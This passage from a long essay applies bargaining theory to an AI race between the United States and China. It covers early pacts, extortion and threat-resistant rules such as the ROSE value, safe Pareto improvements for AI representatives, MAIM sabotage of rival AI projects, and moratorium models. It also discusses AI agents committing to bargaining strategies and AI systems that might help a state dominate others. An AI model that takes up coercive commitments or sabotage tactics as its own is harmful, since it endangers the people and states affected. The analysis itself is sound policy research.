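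Dividing the surplus equally in units would give China 30 per cent instead of 12. That might be fairer, but it requires judging that a unit counts the same for both countries, which does not follow from Nash's conditions.

An early deal at even odds is therefore equal because the two countries have equal power, not because power has stopped mattering. Behind Rawls's veil, by contrast, a negotiator who didn't know which country she represented would choose an even split in this model even if she knew that one of them had a 90 per cent chance of winning. Real negotiators know which side they are on, which is why the United States gets 38 percentage points more than an even split when it has that 90 per cent chance.

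The appendix to Forethought's paper states the claim more carefully than the summary does. It describes the uncertainty before an intelligence explosion as a partial veil, under which agreements will come closer to maximising total welfare the more symmetric the ignorance is. The claim is reasonable with that qualification, but it means that an early pact is not automatically fair to a country that is already behind.

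If both sides expect the terms to depend on their odds of winning, negotiations could encourage the race. A country that raised its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent before signing would raise its Nash share from 50 to about 59 per cent. A commitment to split the resources equally, or by population, would remove this incentive. This is Yudkowsky's point about avoiding a motive to fight, and it gives even a self-interested government some reason to prefer a baseline that ignores the odds.

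### Signing now or waiting

Each country might hope to get better terms by waiting. Tomasik compares an early compromise to selling a young company, and warns that a movement that expects to grow could settle for too little. Forethought replies, in effect, that both sides should already include any growth they both expect in their estimate of the odds. If they agree that the United States will probably pull ahead, it is already the favourite. The odds can still change, but neither side can predict in which direction.

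Suppose the odds are even today and will move next year to 90 per cent for one country or the other, with equal probability. If the two countries wait and then use the Nash solution, each has an even chance of getting about 8,850 units or about 1,150. Given how much they dislike risk, that prospect is worth about 3,200 units to each, compared with the 5,000 each could get by signing now. Waiting also reduces the surplus available to them from 9,800 to 6,016.

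Forethought proves that the expected surplus shrinks in this way whatever the current odds. The surplus is a concave function of the odds, so it falls more when they move away from even than it rises when they move the same amount toward even.

The favourite may still want to wait if it expects the surplus to be divided equally in units. Suppose the American chance of winning is 80 per cent and will move to either 70 or 90. If the two countries settle now, the United States gets about 5,790 units and China 4,210. Waiting is worth about 6,090 to the United States and 3,760 to China. China could offer the United States 6,100 units today and keep 3,900, which both would prefer to waiting. Under the Nash solution, China does not need to make this concession, because both countries already do slightly better by signing at once.

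So a weaker country can get an early deal, but only by making a further concession to the stronger one. These calculations assume that the deal will hold. Otherwise, China would be making a concession in return for a promise that the United States might later break.

### Keeping the agreement when one side is ahead

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* notes that before the race ends, a country may value a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it, but the winner has no incentive to share afterwards. In the even-split pact, the winner could double its resources by breaking its word.

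Powell's argument about rapid shifts in power applies to such a pact. A country that expects to become much weaker has little reason to trust terms that the other country will soon be able to overturn, and it may prefer to fight while it still can. Conventional penalties such as sanctions and a damaged reputation won't deter a country from breaking the pact if it is about to become too strong to punish.

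The value of a pact therefore depends on how far the balance can shift before the countries renegotiate it or the winner ignores it. If the odds start even, a pact that holds throughout is worth 5,000 units to each country. If the countries will renegotiate when either has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the pact is worth about 3,200, as in the example above. If they will renegotiate when either has a 99 per cent chance, it is worth about 1,230. If the winner can ignore it at the end, it is worth only 100 units, the same as the race itself.

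Forethought suggests several ways to make a pact hold:

- The countries could grow in step and punish small violations before they become decisive. Each would have to be able to observe the other, and both would have to care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences partly for this kind of reason, since two countries that remain vulnerable have less to gain from cheating.
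- Each country could give AI systems the authority to retaliate against violations, or to impose costs on its own government if it broke the agreement. The other country would need to verify that the systems really would do so.
- They could build a joint military force that AI systems would control and that would enforce the treaty against both. A human-run force of this kind would be an obvious target for capture, but a jointly designed AI might be easier to inspect and harder to corrupt.
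- They could merge important functions, much as members of the European Union did with trade policy, so that each came to rely on the other.

The paper's assessment of whether these methods would work is uncertain but more hopeful than not. The main obstacle seems to be secrecy. Inspectors and satellites can count missile silos, but a country might gain a decisive lead through technology that is easy to accumulate in secret. An AI enforcer would help only if both countries already knew how to build one that neither could subvert, and trusted it before it had been tested in a real crisis.

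A reader of Forethought's summary objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. The history of treaties gives this objection strong support, but even a pact with a modest chance of holding could be worth signing. Suppose the two countries are equally likely to win the race, and a pact has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If its failure would simply return them to an even race, the pact is worth about 700 units to each, seven times as much as racing. A country that disarmed in reliance on the pact could do much worse, however, because it would not return to an even race if the other side cheated.

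### One AI, or none

When Forethought and finm (2026) posted the same summary on a forum, several readers questioned whether a division between two powers was the right aim. Forethought had argued that even two rival systems would be better than one autocrat imposing a single set of values, because they would leave room for comparison, competition and moral trade. One reader, OscarD, worried that the two camps might keep threatening each other or fight.

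He proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence that gave some weight to each country's values. This would reduce the need to enforce a boundary between them, and the AI could find compromises internally, as in a moral parliament. But the two governments would first have to bargain over how much weight each set of values received and how to train the system, and the country more likely to win the race could still demand terms that reflected its odds of winning.

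Michael Dickens argued in the same discussion that if the countries were willing to cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. In Powell's model, the odds of winning a fight matter much less when both states prefer the status quo to fighting. An agreement not to build would be meant to create such a status quo, though either country could still threaten to resume the race.

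### The danger of deciding too early

Countries that wait to learn who will win also learn other things, such as how valuable the resources are and what they would want to do with them. A government that signs early may therefore regret the terms later, even if it judged the odds correctly. Forethought notes that officials might also rely on advice from AI systems they do not fully understand or trust.

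One response is to limit the pact's term. It could cover only the resources that countries are likely to use in the next 20 years and leave the rest for later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. For AI, however, an expiry date brings back the problem of renegotiation and gives both countries a reason to race for an advantage before that date.

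Another is to leave the details to wiser decision-makers. The countries could let a future AI system void terms that were clearly ill-judged when they were agreed. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the forum discussion that they might specify only general principles of exchange and trust smarter successors to interpret them fairly. This would reduce the risk of locking in a mistake, but it would also give a stronger country more room to insist on its own interpretation, so it works best if someone independent of both countries has the final say.

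Forethought considers capping how much individuals can stake on early deals, perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual resources. A similar limit might work well between states. Suppose the United States and China guarantee each other a tenth of the 10,000 units and leave the rest to the winner. The winner has 9,000 units and the loser 1,000. At even odds, this pact is worth 3,000 units to each country. It provides much of the benefit of an even split, and the two countries have to decide far less in advance.

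A stronger favourite would also accept such a guarantee. In the model, a country with a 98 per cent chance of winning would still prefer it to an unrestricted race, whereas a country would reject an even split if its chance of winning were above 92 per cent. The winner would also have less reason to cheat, since breaking the promise would raise its resources by only a ninth, while breaking an even split would double them. But both countries would still want very much to win, so the guarantee would do little to slow a dangerous race.

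Guaranteeing the loser a minimum share does not protect other countries. Forethought defends early deals partly by arguing that they help the parties and hurt no one, but other countries would face the risks of the race without taking part in the negotiations. If the United States and China set aside 5 per cent of the resources for them, an even split of the rest would still give each 4,750 units. With even odds of winning, both would be far better off than if they raced. The girl in Azerbaijan has no threat she could use to demand that share, so it would have to come from the two governments' sense of fairness or from pressure by countries that could withhold something those governments need.

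## Extortion and bargaining rules that ignore threats

A party with nothing useful to offer or withhold can still have bargaining power if it can do damage. In the earlier examples, threats changed how two countries divided something they could build together. In pure extortion there is nothing to build, and the victim makes concessions only because of the threat.

### The price of a crop

Suppose A and B are farmers. A can leave B's crop alone, in which case both get 0, or burn it, which costs A 1 and B 10. They have nothing to gain from cooperating. Under Nash's 1953 theory, A threatens to burn the crop, and the threat point is (−1, −10). Leaving the crop alone saves 11 in total. Splitting that saving equally puts each farmer 5.5 above the threat point, so B pays A 4.5.

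This is worse than rewarding a country for being able to build AI alone, because a country that invests in that ability at least gets better at building AI, whereas a farmer who invests in a torch produces nothing with it. If a torch costs 4, A will buy one to get the 4.5, and the two farmers together will be 4 poorer. If a bigger torch could do 20 units of damage, B would pay 9.5, and A would spend up to 9.5 on the torch.

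Suppose B can also buy a torch on the same terms and threaten A's crop. When both have torches, the threats cancel out and nobody pays. But a farmer without a torch has to pay 4.5 to a neighbour who has one, so each does better by buying one, whatever the other does. Each ends up with −4, but would have had 0 if torches did not exist.

A threat is worth less if it costs more to carry out. If burning the crop cost A 5 instead of 1, B would pay only 2.5, and if it cost 10, B would pay nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, prefer this way of valuing threats to Lloyd Shapley's older method, which ignores the cost to the threatener and would have B pay 5 in every case. They also note that under the usual analysis of non-cooperative games, a threat like A's is not credible, because A would gain nothing by burning the crop after B had refused to pay. They argue that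 parties who negotiate binding deals can't ignore such threats.

### Telling a threat from an offer

Extortion is hard to identify in bargaining theory because its payoffs look like those of an ordinary trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the two farmers' position in general terms: they are negotiating a price for not carrying out the threat, and both prefer a deal to the worst case. A buyer and a seller with 11 units to gain from a sale would also get 5.5 each. One difference is the signal the deal sends to others, which the payoffs don't include. A shopkeeper benefits from being known to accept fair prices, but a farmer known for paying arsonists may attract more of them.

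The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers in his essay *Coercion* (1969) by comparing a proposal with a baseline, which is what the recipient could otherwise expect. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if accepting it would leave the recipient better off. "Expect" can mean what would normally happen or what morality requires. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what the owner usually does, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the recipient's preferred baseline may be the relevant one, which would make this proposal a threat.

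With this moralised baseline, the farmers bargain from (0, 0) and B pays nothing. This holds even if A has burned the crop every year for a decade, since A still ought not to burn it. But to set the baseline, we must first decide what A owes B. If the field belonged to A and B had planted it without permission, A might have the right to clear the crop, and might legitimately demand money to leave it alone.

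The researcher Stuart Armstrong gives conditions for extortion in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter must like surrender best and must lose by carrying out the threat. The victim must end up worse off than in the default outcome, whether the victim surrenders or the extorter carries out the threat. The farmers meet these conditions when the default is an unburned crop. A shopkeeper who threatens to keep his goods does not, because a customer who walks away is no worse off than before.

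Agreeing on the default is the hard part. In Armstrong's example of the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong also considers a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. If he followed them, this is plainly blackmail. If they happened to walk into a picture he was taking of someone else, he might call the price a fee for suppressing it. The case is harder to classify if he happens to work where couples tend to meet.

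### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the main theories of bargaining and arbitration agree on one answer when the parties can pay each other. They call it the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Calculating it involves dividing the game into a cooperative part, in which the players have identical interests, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a pair of actions gives the players payoffs a and b, both get (a + b)/2 in the cooperative part. In the competitive part, the first gets (a − b)/2 and the second gets (b − a)/2. Each player's coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the payoff that player can guarantee in the competitive part.

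Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors choosing between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If both go to the beach, they split the customers equally and earn a total of $400. If the second goes to the airport instead, the total rises to $680. The coco value gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160 to move, which seems a reasonable price for giving up half of the beach customers.

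In the farmers' game, the cooperative part gives each farmer 0 if A leaves the crop alone and −5.5 if A burns it, so the best payoff in that part is 0 each. In the competitive part, burning gives A 4.5 and B −4.5. Under the coco value, B therefore still pays A, the extorter, 4.5. That may be right as a prediction, but it is a strange rule for an arbitrator to adopt.

Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. One of them, monotonicity in strategies, requires that a player never lose by having more options. They defend it on the ground that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing what they can do. Diffractor (2022), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, identifies this as the condition to drop in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, and points out that under the coco value, an option worth nothing to its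 owner that would cost someone else $1,000 earns its owner a payment of $500. The condition is also doubtful when two drivers are heading for a collision. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, the other driver will swerve. If the first driver becomes able to swerve, the other can reasonably ask that they take turns swerving, so the first driver loses by gaining an option.

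### The ROSE value

Diffractor's first remedy was to set the fallback at what each party would actually choose if the talks failed. A would lose 1 by burning the crop, so the fallback is (0, 0) and B pays nothing. But if A came to enjoy fires enough to gain 0.1 from burning the crop, the fallback would become (0.1, −10), and an equal split of the saving would leave A with 5.05. This small change in taste raises the payment from nothing to about half the crop, so A has a strong incentive to acquire it.

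Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties, it is the average of what they would get in two imaginary negotiations:

- In one, A acts first. A assumes that B will otherwise do whatever is best for B, and pays B just enough to cooperate. B then collects any further gains that the two can find.
- In the other, B acts first and A second.

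If A acts first, burning the crop lowers B's no-deal payoff by 10 but lowers the total by 11, so A ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would get by leaving the crop alone. If B acts first, A would leave the crop alone anyway, so B has no reason to pay. The ROSE value is therefore 0 for both. If burning the crop gained A 0.1, B would pay 0.1, the amount A gave up by not burning it.

Diffractor proved that no other rule will do in cases like this one, where one party can act and the other can only pay, if the rule is to meet these conditions:

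- The outcome is efficient.
- Each party gets at least what it can guarantee for itself.
- Duplicate options change nothing.
- The party that can act never loses by having more options.
- A costless way of destroying the other's payoff changes nothing.

The ROSE value also limits what threats can gain in the bargain over 100 units of AI influence. Country A, with fallbacks of 60 for itself and 10 for B, could raise its Nash share from 75 to 85 by committing to a response that would leave it with 50 and B with −20 if talks failed. Under the ROSE value, a fallback matters only as a limit on what the other side can demand. With the threat, A could demand at most all 100 units, and B could demand at most 50, because A would refuse to take less than the other 50. A's average share across those two cases is 75, the same as without the threat. A could still gain by cutting B's fallback from 10 to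 0 without lowering its own, but it would gain nothing more by pushing B's fallback below 0.

Diffractor acknowledged that conditional threats are a more serious weakness. Suppose A can commit to burning the crop unless B hands over grain worth almost 10. If A acts first, B's best response is to hand over the grain, but if B acts first, A gets nothing. A therefore averages about 5, slightly more than under the coco value.

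| Rule | B pays if burning costs A 1 | B pays if burning gains A 2 | B pays if burning costs A 1 and A can commit to burn unless paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Fallback that A would actually choose | 0 | 6 | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| ROSE value | 0 | 2 | About 5 |

A rule that ignored conditional threats too could easily go too far. A baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away gains nothing by keeping it from a customer, so under the ROSE value she pays practically nothing for it. If they bargain before he bakes, the price covers his ingredients and leaves no profit. He gets half of what the loaf is worth to her only if he can commit to withholding it unless she pays. Payoffs alone give no way to distinguish this commitment from the arsonist's. The difference is that the baker owns the loaf and A does not own the crop, and relying on ownership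 brings back Nozick's moralised baseline.

### Control in place of threats

Armstrong tried a different approach in *Gains from trade* (2013). He argued that when two parties trade, each offers the other influence over its decisions. His rule gives each party a score of 0 for the default outcome and 1 for the outcome it would choose if it controlled the other's decisions as well as its own. The parties then maximise the sum of their scores.

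Armstrong illustrated the rule with a galactic empire and a slug that owns one leaf. The empire could gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, so a leaf is worth one point on the empire's scale. The slug could gain a galaxy by controlling the empire, so a leaf is worth almost nothing on the slug's scale. The empire's preferences therefore dominate the sum, which Armstrong considered a realistic reflection of power.

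If the default is an unburned crop, A's threat to burn it has no effect under this rule. But suppose B's crop of 10 is everything B owns, and A owns property worth 5. Control of B is worth 10 to A, and control of A is worth 5 to B, so each unit counts for a tenth of a point on A's scale and a fifth on B's. The sum is therefore largest when A gives B everything. Readers of the post raised the same objection, that the richer of two people takes everything even if their wealth differs only slightly. Armstrong replied that this happens only when each party values every extra unit as much as the last, and that people who expect to meet many different partners should accept some losses in return for larger gains.

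The rule still relies on a default, and Armstrong asked whether one could do without it. He suggested that the zero on each party's scale might be the outcome if an "anti-agent", with preferences exactly opposite to that party's, controlled the other party's decisions. In the farmers' case, this makes A's ability to burn the crop matter again. B's anti-agent, controlling A, would burn the crop, so B's scale now runs from −10 to 5 and a unit counts for only a fifteenth of a point. A's scale still runs from 0 to 10, because B has no way to hurt A. The sum is now largest when B gives A the entire crop.

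Lying is also a problem for all of these rules. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that under a few assumptions, liars can exploit any bargaining system that always picks an efficient outcome. Under the ROSE value, A can get 4 from B by convincing B that the fire would give A 4 units of pleasure.

### Refusing to pay

B may not need a better rule if it can commit to never paying. A then gets 0 from doing nothing and −1 from burning the crop, so it does nothing. But A can commit first, to burning the crop unless B pays 4.5. B then gets −4.5 from paying and −10 from refusing, so it pays. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the crop burns.

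A less rigid policy is to refuse just often enough to make extortion unprofitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, for parties who disagree about fairness. If A demands 4.5 and B gives in with probability p, A expects 4.5p − (1 − p). This is negative if p is below 2/11, so B can give in about 18 per cent of the time. B still expects to lose about 9 if A makes the threat anyway. The policy helps B much more when carrying out the threat hurts A more. If A lost 9 by burning the crop instead of 1, B could give in to the same demand nearly two thirds of the time without making the threat profitable.

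Refusal also requires the parties to agree on what should be refused. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that independently developed AI systems could differ over what counts as an acceptable bargain, as people do. In one set of ultimatum game experiments, average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. A system that rejects unfair offers to protect itself from exploitation could end up fighting one that considers the same offers generous.

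The two sides could try to agree on a rule first, but A prefers the coco value, which gives it 4.5, and B prefers the ROSE value, which gives A nothing. If the crop burns when they fail to agree on a rule, and they split the gains from agreeing equally, B again pays A 4.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that human developers may be better placed to choose a rule early, because they don't yet know which one will favour them.

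*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes what might happen if nobody settles it. Before two AI agents bargain, each can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time developing new abilities. Each then bargains using a procedure that can depend on the other's. For example, an agent might demand everything from an opponent that it can prove would give in, but accept half from anyone else. An agent could also close its channels so that threats can't influence it, which removes the reason for making them. But if both agents did this, neither would know that their demands were incompatible.

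The model doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that their strategies form an equilibrium. This seems sensible. Most of the rules above describe the outcomes capable bargainers should reach, and a standoff between an extorter and a refuser is dangerous because the two may not reach such an outcome.

### Burning a scarecrow

If some threats are going to fail, one can try to make the failures less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). People who delegate their bargaining to representatives, such as AI systems, sometimes can't predict what the representatives will do. But they may still be able to change the representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, whatever the representatives would have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer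 call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

Suppose B's representative gives in to A's threats 80 per cent of the time. A expects 3.4 and B expects −5.6. B then puts up a worthless scarecrow and instructs its representative to respond to threats against the scarecrow exactly as it would to threats against the crop. If A loses only 0.5 by burning the scarecrow, A prefers to threaten the scarecrow. A then expects 3.5 and B expects −3.6. The scarecrow would also benefit both if the representative gave in half the time, or a tenth of the time, so they don't need to know how often it will give in.

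The improvement lasts only if B's representative keeps treating threats to the scarecrow as seriously as threats to the crop. B would like to stop paying once refusing does it no harm, but A would then go back to threatening the crop. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play two games the same way if the games have the same strategic structure, and B must convince A that B's representative does this.

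According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), safe Pareto improvements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. This makes them easier for a strong party to accept than the ROSE value, but they leave the original injustice in place, since B pays as often as before and A has as much reason to buy a torch. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes plans to test whether AI models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out such improvements. It notes that training models not to endorse such commitments could backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have helped.

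### Could the parties ban threats?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is optimistic about moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that both consider improvements to the world. Its main reservation is about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

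The essay argues that even rare failures could matter enormously, because on many moral views bad outcomes weigh more than good ones. Suppose resources spent on carrying out threats do 50 times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used well. If 2 per cent of all resources went to carrying out threats, the harm would outweigh the good done with the other 98 per cent. If people with better values are less willing to make threats, they could also lose most of what they own to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

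A legal ban is the natural remedy, but Forethought doubts that all the parties would agree to one or that it would last. In the farmer example, if only A can buy a torch, A would lose the income from extortion under a ban, so B might have to pay for A's consent. If both can buy torches, each would end up with −4 without a ban, so both would gladly accept one that leaves them with 0. Agreement is therefore easiest when both sides can harm each other, or when nobody yet knows who will be able to do harm.

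International law already partly bans treaties obtained by threats. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids a treaty if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of international law in the United Nations Charter. The article covers only unlawful force, so it relies on a normative baseline. Under Article 75, an aggressor can't use the convention to escape treaty obligations that follow from lawful measures against its aggression.

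At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of developing countries proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration, which did not void treaties obtained that way. A treaty would therefore be void if country A got country B to sign by threatening to bomb B's laboratories, but it would probably stand if A got the signature by pressing other countries to stop selling chips to B. Gauthier's proviso would rule out both tactics.

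Even when Article 52 applies, the state alleging a threat has to prove it. In 1973, Iceland argued that it had made a fisheries agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The International Court of Justice accepted that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but it dismissed Iceland's accusation as too vague and unsupported by evidence.

Voiding a treaty also doesn't remove the threat that produced it. If a court cancelled B's promise to pay 4.5, A would still have the torch, and B might prefer to keep paying. The law helps B mainly if A expects other states to refuse to recognise what it extorts, or to punish it for carrying out the threat.

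## Sabotage threats and draft treaties on superintelligence

The farmer with a torch used a threat to take part of his neighbour's crop. Some strategists think a similar threat could stop one country from taking control of everything. If a country can build advanced AI alone, its rivals could worsen its fallback by wrecking its AI programme.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals will disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, without any treaty.

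The sabotage could escalate in steps. Rivals would first spy on developers' phones and messages. They could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which a developer might mistake for bad luck because training runs are unpredictable. Next they would launch open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

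In the bargain over 100 units of influence, country A had a fallback of 60 because it could build alone, and B had 10. Suppose B's sabotage would cut A's fallback to 20 and leave B's at 10. The Nash solution would move from 75/25 to 55/45. If the sabotage had only an even chance of working, A's expected fallback would be 40 and A would get 65. If instead going alone would end the talks and a stalemate gave both countries nothing, successful sabotage would move the split from 60/40 to 50/50, because A would get more from an even split than the 20 it could get alone.

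The 55/45 split relies on a threat that B gains nothing by carrying out, since B gets 10 either way. If A would retaliate and leave B with nothing, the formula gives 60/40, but only if B has bound itself to strike. Otherwise A can expect B to back down, and can hold out for 75. Without that commitment, B's threat is credible only if sabotage would leave B better off than A's success would. If sabotage would leave B with 20, for example, the split is 50/50. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect assume that this condition holds, since they expect states to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival.

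### Does sabotage level the bargain?

B gains 20 units in the 55/45 case because it has capable hackers, spies and missiles. These don't give it a better claim to influence than it had before. But if A's success would leave B worse off than if A had no programme, B has a stronger moral case than the farmer with the torch.

Few countries have these capabilities. A third country, C, might have a fallback of 5 and no means of sabotage. If every deal needs the consent of all three, they share the surplus equally, and B and C gain equally from B's threat. Without the threat, A, B and C get about 68, 18 and 13 units. With it, they get about 42, 32 and 27. But if A and B can settle without C, then C keeps its 5, A gets 52.5 and B gets 42.5. So MAIM mostly replaces one kind of power with another, and a country that can't sabotage anyone benefits only if the others need its agreement.

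### Problems with the scheme

B has to know what A is building. This is easiest while frontier AI needs enormous data centres. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continues, a dangerous project could eventually fit into a facility that a government can hide.

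It is also unclear when B should strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and most of the chips that could train a superintelligence also run ordinary commercial services. B might wait so long that A already has a decisive advantage, or strike so early that it attacks A's technology industry for no good reason. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threshold for a strike is hard to define, and they recommend inspections to separate dangerous projects from acceptable ones.

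*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium partly because states could not verify it, yet its own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs much of the same information. Under a moratorium, though, each state must be confident enough in the other's restraint to stop its own work, while under MAIM it only needs enough suspicion to attack. This makes MAIM easier to start, but also more likely to lead to mistaken attacks.

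Covert sabotage may also fail as a deterrent because A could mistake an attack for a software bug. The attack would then delay A's project, but A wouldn't learn that going alone is futile. Open attacks make this clearer but carry a greater risk of war. B may also become less able to carry them out as A's AI gets better at defending networks.

Finally, the danger that would justify sabotage may not exist. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that nobody knows whether AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, because that country would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. A rival that shares this doubt has less reason to risk a war. Even Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as a way to gain time for better inspections and joint off-switches.

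### Promising not to trample

The leader could also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they ask how the United States could convince others that it would not do this. They ask out of concern for American interests, since rivals who expect to be trampled might start a war to prevent it.

The main difficulty, as with any pact made before the race ends, is that penalties may not deter a country that has pulled far ahead. American leaders may also change, or want different things once dominance is within reach.

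Suppose A would hold 60 units if it left B alone and 100 if it trampled B. Spending 30 on a gesture of goodwill would reduce these to 30 and 70, so A would still gain 40 by trampling B. An aggressive government would be at least as willing to make the gesture as a peaceful one, because it has more to gain from fooling B. It would be better for A to put assets worth more than 40 into escrow and forfeit them if it trampled B. But if AI made A vastly richer, A might not miss the assets, and it might be strong enough to seize them back.

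More ambitiously, A could build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help it trample anyone. Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse such requests. B would also have to inspect the systems it knows about and rule out secret ones. Even a system that refused might help design a successor that didn't, or invent something with an unforeseen military use.

These obstacles are largest when B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B would have 20 units after sabotaging A, 30 if A succeeded and left it alone, and nothing if A trampled it. If B is sure that A's success would bring a decisive advantage, it will hold back from sabotage only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is below a third. If B thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, it will hold back unless it thinks the chance that A would use the advantage to trample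 it is above five sixths. Modest measures could then be enough. Patell and Guest suggest sustained diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave.

A could also change the bargain by committing to restraint. If A convincingly committed to leave B with 30 after going alone, and still kept 60 itself, the split would be 65/35. A would get ten more than the 55 it gets under the threat of sabotage, but ten less than the 75 it would get if B posed no threat and A promised nothing.

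### When a pause is in a state's own interest

So far, each country has wanted to build superintelligence if it could. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a self-interested state would prefer a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which is equally bad for both states. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1.

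The table gives the results when the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. In the last column, one state would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice.

| Stable outcome | Cost of lost control if the states are evenly matched | Cost of lost control if one has a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
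| Each pauses only if it expects the other to pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A pause becomes easier if winning matters less. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also lowers both thresholds.

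Bargaining is most interesting when only the leader pauses, as happens at a cost of 2. Without an agreement, the leader's expected payoff is about 0.51 and the trailing state's is 0.21. If both paused, the payoffs would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the trailing state would want compensation. If the two could divide the prize however they liked, an equal split of the gains from pausing would give the leader 0.65 and the trailing state 0.35. The trailing state's share is nearly three times its chance of winning because its willingness to cut corners endangers the leader. The weaker side doesn't need to commit to racing to have this threat advantage, since racing is already its best choice. The advantage is hardly a fairer basis for a settlement than the ability to build alone.

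Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. This is decent evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government puts the cost above 1.6. The model also has only two players, who move once and know the size of each other's lead. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

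*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that AI compares badly with past arms control on most of eight dimensions, and that racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, if the payoffs meet certain conditions. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this means that losing control is not bad enough to deter a race. The two papers therefore disagree much more about how governments value the outcomes than about the logic.

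### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a full treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much to train its R1 model, so the limit would stop frontier training. Parties would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility and ban research that makes AI more capable in general. People could keep using existing models.

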